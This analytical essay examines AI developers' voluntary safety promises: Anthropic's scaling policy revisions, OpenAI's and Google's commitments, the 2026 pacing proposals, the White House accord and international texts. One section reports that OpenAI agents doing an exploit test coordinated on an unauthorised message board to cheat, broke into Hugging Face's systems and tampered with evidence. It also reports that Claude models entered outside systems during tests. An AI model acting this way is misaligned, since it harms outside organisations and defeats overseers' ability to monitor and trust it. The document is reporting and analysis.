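Anthropic's limits on itself always had an exception, which the company later widened, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could also lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to press the US government to regulate.

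Many people nevertheless took the promise as firm, and Anthropic's staff encouraged them to. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) collects examples. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger rebuked a critic who found the conditions for a pause unclear, replying that they were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise.

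### The safeguards of May 2025

The policy first required something expensive when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could not rule out from its tests that the model would help novices build biological weapons, so it applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards without being sure that the model had crossed the threshold for them. These included filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic's researchers had reported in January 2025 that an early version of such filters added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run a model. Anthropic (2026) later judged that it had put the whole standard in place at "reasonable costs".

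Anthropic kept this promise, but it had first made it easier to keep. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The company said that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused the company of retreating just as the policy began to matter. The filters also worked less well than Anthropic believed, since one of them had the eleven-month gap that the company disclosed in August 2026.

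Anthropic had already loosened a rule in October 2024, when it admitted finishing one round of tests three days late and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. It argued that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. That may be true, but the company alone decided that its rule was wrong and what should replace it.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not. It argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if one developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. By Anthropic's own account this situation had not yet arisen, so the company withdrew the promise before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

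In its announcement, Anthropic described three difficulties:

- The evidence of danger was ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
- American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth, so the government action that Anthropic had hoped for was slow to arrive.
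- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had called its highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

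Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work, search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and fund ambitious security research. It recommends that the industry go much further and make a strong argument that even the most powerful states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model, but it "cannot commit" to meeting that recommendation by itself.

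The company kept its ASL-3 safeguards and now also publishes a risk report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must approve the report if the company justifies going ahead partly by citing risks that other developers already create.

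### What Anthropic promises if its rivals are careful

Appendix A of the policy contains Anthropic's promises about competitors. These promises concern "highly capable" models, a term that at first meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
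| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and delay until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

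The conditions on these pledges leave a large gap. Anthropic's duty to delay while it leads ends if any competitor is close, and its duty to match careful competitors ends if even one competitor near the frontier is careless. The appendix therefore requires no delay in a close race with one careless developer, which is the case Anthropic worries about.

Anthropic also decides for itself whether each situation applies, and admits it will often lack the information to know. Alder and Birch could each rely on a conditional pledge because both had signed the same document, but only Anthropic has signed Appendix A. Appendix A would be worth more if rivals made matching pledges and let outside assessors report on their precautions.

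### Honest revision or broken promise

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later viewed it more favorably. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which Anthropic believed would make it lose its influence. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they think was best. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

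They still see a loss, because a pause by Anthropic would have been a believable signal of danger and might have moved governments to act. Reporting that the risk is unacceptable while justifying a release will have less effect. Other companies may also cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also point out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were lax, and now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals are careful or far behind.

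Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance, but considers the change a breach of a promise people had relied on. The old exception applied when a rival had passed a threshold or was about to, while the new policy lets Anthropic go first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argued that Anthropic's staff had used the promise to dismiss critics and recruit people worried about safety. He said they had also used it to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation.

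Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, accepted part of this. He wrote that many employees had presented the commitments in 2023 and 2024 as far more ironclad than they were, which "reflected pretty poor judgement and merits criticism". But he thinks the new policy is better, and that trying the old one voluntarily was useful because it showed, before any legislature had written precise thresholds into law, that nobody could sensibly set them years in advance. Some legislatures have since required developers to publish frameworks, one of Anthropic's original aims.

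### The policy since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 clarified that the company might pause even where Appendix A does not require it, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company would "strongly consider" doing so. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, guarantees the fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, whereas all staff with regular clearance used to receive them. Anthropic still listed Version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

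The threshold for automated AI research changed most. Until February 2026, a model reached it if it could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Anthropic then had to explain how it had reduced the risks from a misaligned model to an acceptable level. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but said that this was increasingly difficult to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy abolished the threshold. Thomas says that staff had discussed a policy like version 3.0 since January 2025, so the difficulty with Opus 4.6 probably did not cause the change. The change still freed Anthropic from a demanding duty shortly before it might have applied.

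Under the current definition, models cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. If computing power and better methods together normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would bring about an 81-fold gain in the same time. The company does not count cases where AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes.

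Even this definition left room for doubt. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate that progress was running at 1.97 times the baseline, just short of double. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Crossing the threshold triggers the monitoring, security research and outside review that Anthropic had planned, but it triggers a pause only if one of the situations in Appendix A applies. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

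Anthropic has met some of its softer goals. It planned to have, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that worked at least as well as paying outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished in October, though the company itself judged the result.

Mowshowitz wrote in April that he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. In November, Amodei announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused general releases of new advanced models.

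### OpenAI's charter, computing power and competitor clause

OpenAI made an even more generous promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, which arguably met that condition. OpenAI kept competing. It could reply that Anthropic was not ahead, or that the two companies meant different things by powerful AI. Nobody could show that OpenAI had broken its promise, because the charter left OpenAI to judge its rival's values and chances of success.

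In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years on superalignment, its project to control AI much more capable than people. Less than a year later, both leaders of the superalignment team resigned and OpenAI dissolved it, saying that it would spread the work across the company. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power, even though they were far below the promised amount. The promise had no yearly schedule and no agreed way of counting, so OpenAI could have planned to provide most of the computing power later, but dissolving the team made that hard to believe.

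In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than those of Anthropic's old exception, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. If several companies adopt such clauses, one reckless release could allow all of them to lower their standards.

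### Google's late safety report

Keeping a promise can be inconvenient even when it costs little money. In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on its significant new models, and in Seoul it promised to explain how outsiders such as governments helped assess them. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, saying the release was experimental. On 16 April it published a six-page summary, which critics said lacked detail.

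That August, 60 British legislators accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. Google did publish a safety report, and the dispute was partly about whether the promise covered experimental releases. But millions of people could use the model even when Google called it experimental, and a safety report is most useful before they start.

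### Promises and limits that held

In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its first open-weight language model in years by a few weeks to run more safety tests. Its staff trained the model to be dangerous in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could achieve. In their tests, the model still stayed below the company's "High" threshold, and OpenAI released it on 5 August. In July, OpenAI also applied its stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT Agent, although it lacked definite proof that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

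Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. It instead offered the model to selected organisations that could use it to fix such flaws. The company probably lost sales as a result, though nobody outside it can say how much. Anthropic said that its scaling policy had not required the decision. Version 3.0 of the policy had removed references to cyber operations, so the company went further than it had promised.

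The most expensive case concerned Anthropic's rules on how customers may use its models. In the same week that it dropped its promise to pause, the company refused to let the US Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, which threatened the company's business with other contractors as well as with the government. Mowshowitz, though scathing about the scaling policy, credits Anthropic for refusing, and sees more hope in a company taking a stand now than in its promising to do so later.

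### Why some promises held

| Promise or limit | Cost of keeping it | How clear it was | Could outsiders check? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: assist a rival close to success | Much of its business | Vague | No | Not acted on |
| OpenAI: 20% for superalignment | A large share of a scarce resource | A number, but no schedule | No | Reportedly broken |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards lag | Perhaps its place at the frontier | Vague at higher levels | Partly | Withdrawn before a test |
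| Google: publish safety reports | Small | Mostly clear | Yes | Late |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards | Moderate | Fairly clear | Partly | Kept, with gaps |
| Anthropic: limits on military use | Large | Clear | Yes, by the customer | Kept |

Cost explains much of whether companies kept their promises. They accepted delays of weeks and more expensive filters, but none of these promises made a developer give up its competitive position. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asked whether the authority to stop a release would survive a missed revenue target. That question will matter more as developers answer to public shareholders. But cost cannot be the whole explanation, since Google was late with a promise that demanded little and Anthropic held to an expensive limit.

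A precise promise is easier to enforce only if someone outside the company can check whether it was kept. Outsiders noticed at once that the Gemini report was missing, and Google produced one within weeks, but they had no way to count OpenAI's processors. The Department of War knew exactly which uses Anthropic had refused, and any concession would probably have become public.

Rivals' conduct mattered too. OpenAI introduced similar biological safeguards two months after Anthropic, so Anthropic did not bear the cost alone for long. But no rival had promised to join Anthropic in a pause.

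The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that AI companies break expensive safety promises every time "the bill comes due". Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are an exception, which the company promised in 2023 and delivered in 2025. His claim is more accurate for promises that could make a company lose its lead. But these are only a few cases, and the public is more likely to hear about broken promises than about those kept quietly. Some companies might also have taken the same precautions without any promise, to avoid lawsuits or a scandal.

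### Whether a company may change its mind

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been free to revise it, though he concedes that people could easily have thought otherwise. Nobody could have written sound rules in 2023 for every model of 2026, and a company that never revised its policy would end up following bad rules. Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still thinks the company should answer for having made the promise.

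These positions are compatible. A company that revises a promise openly behaves better than one that breaks it in secret, but openness does not compensate people who took a job or held back a criticism because of the promise, and it does little for rivals who need to know what the company will do next year. The main penalty is damage to the company's reputation, so if critics forgave every honest revision, there would be almost no penalty left. But if critics mainly attack the companies that promise the most, other companies will learn to promise less. One reader of Mowshowitz's post complained that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI for not taking safety seriously.

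Developers could reduce the harm of weakening a safety policy by announcing the change in advance. Anthropic's policy allows it to publish a new version on the day it takes effect. According to Thomas, staff had wide access to drafts of version 3.0 for at least three months before the public saw it, while the company's website still carried the promise to pause. Finke recommended that any state leaving a treaty on AI give four months' notice. A developer could promise the same, which would give employees, rivals and legislators time to respond. Anyone could check whether it had kept that promise by comparing the dates of the announcement and the change.

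## The 2026 attempt by leading developers to slow down together

Anthropic and OpenAI separately loosened their safety policies, each citing what less careful rivals might do. In September 2026, the heads of several competing developers publicly agreed that the whole industry should slow down. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment. The events that led to the agreement began in July, when a test went wrong at OpenAI.

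### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 8 and 20 July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's computers broke out of the company's systems and into those of other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find and exploit software flaws, and no legitimate method could solve all of it.

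According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) summarises METR's account and OpenAI's own, both published in late August. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI ran that July, 1,196 found the board and more than 700 used it to discuss cheating on the test. Agents had been posting there since May, in English or something close to it, and OpenAI repeatedly failed to notice or respond.

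Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Leech and Fraser call the incident the most severe case of misalignment so far because hundreds of agents worked together and tampered with the evidence. Other companies had milder cases. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four in which Claude models entered outsiders' systems without permission during tests, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

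The incident also showed that a company can't keep a promise about how its AI agents will behave if it does not know what they are doing. OpenAI had overlooked the message board for about two months.

### What 1,171 employees asked for

Employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July, with 1,134 signatures at first and 1,171 later. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it), but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

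The statement, which does not mention Hugging Face, warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. It describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Here, people who work at the real companies describe the problem that Alder and Birch faced. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that no actor was willing to stop alone.

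Executives signed the letter alongside employees, so calling it a staff revolt would be misleading. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google's head of AI safety, and Stan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. The signers asked a government to act, whereas the Google employees who protested against Project Maven in 2018 had demanded something their own management could do immediately.

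John Schulman, the chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish common knowledge that the industry might need to coordinate. He also wanted companies to begin designing a way to do so voluntarily, before the government got involved. *Coordinated Pausing* had already proposed one such scheme. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses the relevant work, and other developers pause theirs once notified. They resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. One version of the scheme is completely voluntary and relies on public pressure.

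### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, but it explains why he took seriously an attack that had done little damage.

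Amodei thought that the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he argued, an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He proposed three steps, which could overlap:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
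2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only Anthropic had committed to the first step, admitting evaluators, and it would do so whatever its rivals did. Admitting evaluators makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't slow a company down. Nobody had committed to the second and third steps, which would slow development.

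### A quick yes

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter for investors, recalled that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, agreed to the idea within hours. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, dissented, and Washington then called the idea a hoax. Parekh does not list Zuckerberg on either side, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement.

These answers are weak evidence of what the companies would do. An executive who says yes to a joint slowdown gives up nothing until the others agree on its terms, so one who intends to keep racing can say yes as easily as one who is sincere. Musk started xAI soon after signing the 2023 pause letter.

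The answers still had some value if the main obstacle was a lack of trust, because a public yes from all the executives may change what each expects of the others. They could have signed a conditional pledge that named a limit and took effect once all of them had signed, which would have tested how much they meant their answers. Two weeks later, they signed a quite different document.

### What the White House accord requires

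On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Apart from the signatures, it fits on one page. According to Mascellino, it says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
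2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord sets no deadline or penalty, and says only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

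None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. This probably explains why Huang could sign the accord after rejecting Amodei's plan, and why Trump could support it on the day he vowed not to "stifle" the technology. Six companies agreed on audits, but the accord does not include the slowdown that four executives had endorsed in September.

The audits could still be useful. Outside auditors made no clear difference to Responsible Care, perhaps because they checked procedures instead of results. Under the accord's first layer, auditors could check at least one result, which is whether a company's models have broken into outside systems. But the accord does not say what a company must show to pass, and as Wheeler objected, the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

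Amodei called the accord "a start". Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu writes that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as mission accomplished. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was weighing whether to give the accord legal force.

### Outsiders inside the companies

The signers have followed through most clearly by admitting embedded evaluators, which carries out Amodei's first step and goes further than the accord's third layer requires. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

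| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators | Six METR staff, plus other evaluators with less access | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Like an employee's, for the METR staff | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports; the others have more limited rights | The assessors publish independently |
| What the company can hold back | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

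Anthropic made a real concession by giving up its veto, which it could have used to block the review of its risk report that METR published that same month. On paper, METR's right to publish also looks slightly stronger at Anthropic than at OpenAI, which may ask an assessor to delay publication. But the power to redact may matter more than either difference, because Anthropic removed much of METR's best evidence from the November assessment.

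METR now works inside both companies. In theory, it could tell each whether the other was keeping a joint promise without revealing any secrets, and detecting broken promises sooner would make a slowdown easier to sustain. But the companies have not yet made a joint promise about pace.

The accord deserves little credit for Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators, because Anthropic had promised to do so 17 days before signing. OpenAI's agreements are better evidence that the accord had some effect, since OpenAI made them after the accord. But the Hugging Face attack had damaged OpenAI's reputation, and OpenAI might have admitted outsiders anyway to repair it.

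### Anthropic delays its next model

Amodei went further in his second essay, published on 30 November, and proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI, and block models whose capabilities had outgrown their safeguards. Anthropic had already taken some steps in this direction on its own.

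Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January.

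Anthropic also began moving more than 100 technical staff from developing models to alignment, security and monitoring, after moving dozens earlier in the autumn. It limited internal use of one frontier model until it had tested the model further. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters to guard its models from theft.

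Anthropic's other new step is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the model immediately. Amodei wants a law to set the wait at 60 to 90 days at first, more than four times as long as Anthropic's.

Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause alone in February, but nine months later it delayed a model without waiting for other developers to do the same. The two decisions are consistent if a company can withstand a six-week delay but not an open-ended pause. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

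### How much time the delay buys

The six-week training delay may affect Anthropic's business much more than it affects the date when AI becomes dangerous. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect on that date with a mathematical model of how AI speeds up AI research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reported the next day that, in the model's median result, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

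The estimate is so low because Anthropic's researchers can still run smaller experiments and improve their methods during the six weeks, so the training run that starts in January can be better than the one it replaced. Amodei acknowledges this, but expects the continuing work to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. On Lifland's figures, it would make up more than nine-tenths. They may disagree partly because they are measuring different things. A particular Claude model could arrive weeks late while the industry's progress toward dangerous capabilities hardly slowed.

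Other proposals would do more, according to Lifland and to *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also from the AI Futures Project.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait for each new model, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all office work |
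| A 60- to 90-day wait for every improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same two milestones |
| A 15 per cent cap on the share of computing power used to improve capabilities, from January 2027 | About a year before an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly |

A waiting period has a limited effect because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is usually only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to calculate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126. These results are similar to Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, since both come from the same model.

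All these numbers are highly uncertain. Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges, and the forecasters expect AI to automate its own development soon, which many people doubt. But Amodei wanted an extra year or two, and by these estimates even the waiting period he would write into law would add only a few months, a gap too large for small errors to explain.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was more critical. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposed that Anthropic would train six more generations of models before losing control of them, and that all progress would stop during each 14-day wait. The waits would then total 84 days. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whether or not its rivals do the same. Amodei answers such critics by arguing that stopping is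 neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

There are benefits besides calendar time, however. Closing 18,000 security holes makes Anthropic's models harder to steal even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day as before, and 100 more people working on safety can do more in the time available. The delay also gives Anthropic practice in slowing down, which Lifland also counts in favour of the waiting period.

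### Limits that rivals could share

A joint slowdown needs a limit that each company can recognise and an outsider can check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with better models scoring lower. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Developers would commit not to go below a common limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete goal.

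This came closer to a joint promise than the executives' quick agreement in September, because it named something to measure. Pachocki himself pointed out that scores are hard to compare between companies, are a poor guide to specific dangers, and miss improvements made after pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that companies could game the limit. It says a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it might stay within the limit while being as dangerous as any other.

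Larsen and colleagues consider such a limit worthwhile but prefer other measures. Under the plan by Larsen and Dean, companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and improving capabilities, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. The companies would then shift computing power away from improving capabilities. In one illustration, the share for improving capabilities falls from 64 to 19 per cent, while the share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Restraint would cost companies less because they could keep earning money from their existing models. Such a disclosure rule would also have made it possible to check whether OpenAI kept its earlier promise of computing power to its superalignment team.

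### How the attempt does on the four tests

The number of participants depends on whether joining means endorsing the slowdown, signing the accord or delaying a model. The accord included Meta and xAI, which had received poor grades in the July *AI Safety Index*, so it extended beyond the most careful companies. But Microsoft did not sign, although Nadella had endorsed the slowdown, and no developer outside the United States signed. Only Anthropic delayed a model as part of Amodei's plan. Rojas notes that OpenAI and Google had kept up their frequent updates, and Anthropic had released new models in September, October and November.

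The evaluator agreements are more demanding than earlier pledges because they let outsiders see evidence that auditors of the 2023 White House commitments never could. The accord calls for sensible management but doesn't define what would be good enough. Both contain almost nothing that would slow AI, and the one measure that does slow a company's training appears to delay it by a few days.

Companies have begun to do some of what they promised. Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in, and METR has already used its access at Anthropic to publish a judgement that outsiders could hardly have reached. The training delay had also partly happened by the time Amodei announced it, because the month in which training should have begun was over. The 14-day wait is harder to judge, because Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and only someone inside the company could tell whether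 its researchers had used one early.

It is not yet clear whether these steps will last. Amodei describes them as experiments and hopes to formalise them over time, so Anthropic could end them without breaking a promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not. The decision in January will help show whether the steps can withstand competition. If a rival releases a much better model over the winter, Anthropic will have a strong commercial reason to begin training even if its security is not ready.

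### What moved the companies

Alarm best explains the timing. Amodei named the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons, and the accord's wording about models that hack other systems came after disclosures by three signers. Private warnings seem to have had less influence than public failures. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

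Employees helped make it respectable for AI companies to discuss slowing down, and Amodei's plan took its name from their statement. It is hard to tell how much pressure they put on their employers, because so many of the signers were leaders at those companies.

The government rejected the idea of slowing down, then gathered the companies to agree on audits, and the accord reflects both positions. By the time of Amodei's second essay, the threat of a stricter law had grown. Lotz observes that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift after the midterm elections, and that calls for new restrictions were building. Companies often restrain themselves when they expect legislation, as the research on toxic chemicals found. But Amodei asked for federal rules that would leave states free to be stricter, which suggests that he wasn't only trying to prevent a law.

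The events are also consistent with commercial self-interest. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic announced its training delay less than two weeks after its own listing, and Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day. One morning's share price proves little, but investors evidently did not expect the six-week delay to do serious damage. A leading company also loses less than the companies behind it if everyone slows down, and Amodei promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice commercial advantage.

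These motives are hard to separate because in the autumn of 2026 they mostly led to the same actions. A company could admit evaluators because it feared its own models, or to keep its staff, satisfy Washington or reassure investors. The motives would lead to different actions if a developer began to lose its place at the frontier by slowing down, but so far none of the signers has accepted a limit that would have that effect.

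## Whether voluntary cooperation reaches across borders

All six companies that signed the White House accord are American. Chinese developers publish open-weight models a few months after American companies release closed models of similar ability. Cooperation among American companies alone could therefore fail even if every signer behaves well. Since 2023, governments have tried to extend cooperation across borders, mostly through nonbinding texts.

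### Five international texts

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union declared that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed. The declaration set no limits on anyone, but the summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*.

A few days earlier, the G7 group of rich democracies had issued its Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers. In February 2025, the OECD launched a way for companies to report on their use of the code, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). About 20 organisations answered the first questionnaire. Their answers are easier to compare than safety frameworks that each company writes in its own format, but the OECD does not check whether the answers are true.

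| Text | Who signed or took part | What it asks for | Checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | G7 governments issued it; companies choose whether to follow it | 11 measures, including testing models and reporting incidents | Companies report on themselves |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Cooperation in understanding the risks | None |
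| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, including China but not the US or UK | Open, inclusive and ethical AI | None |
| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | Indian and foreign developers | Anonymised statistics on how people use AI, and better testing in more languages | None |
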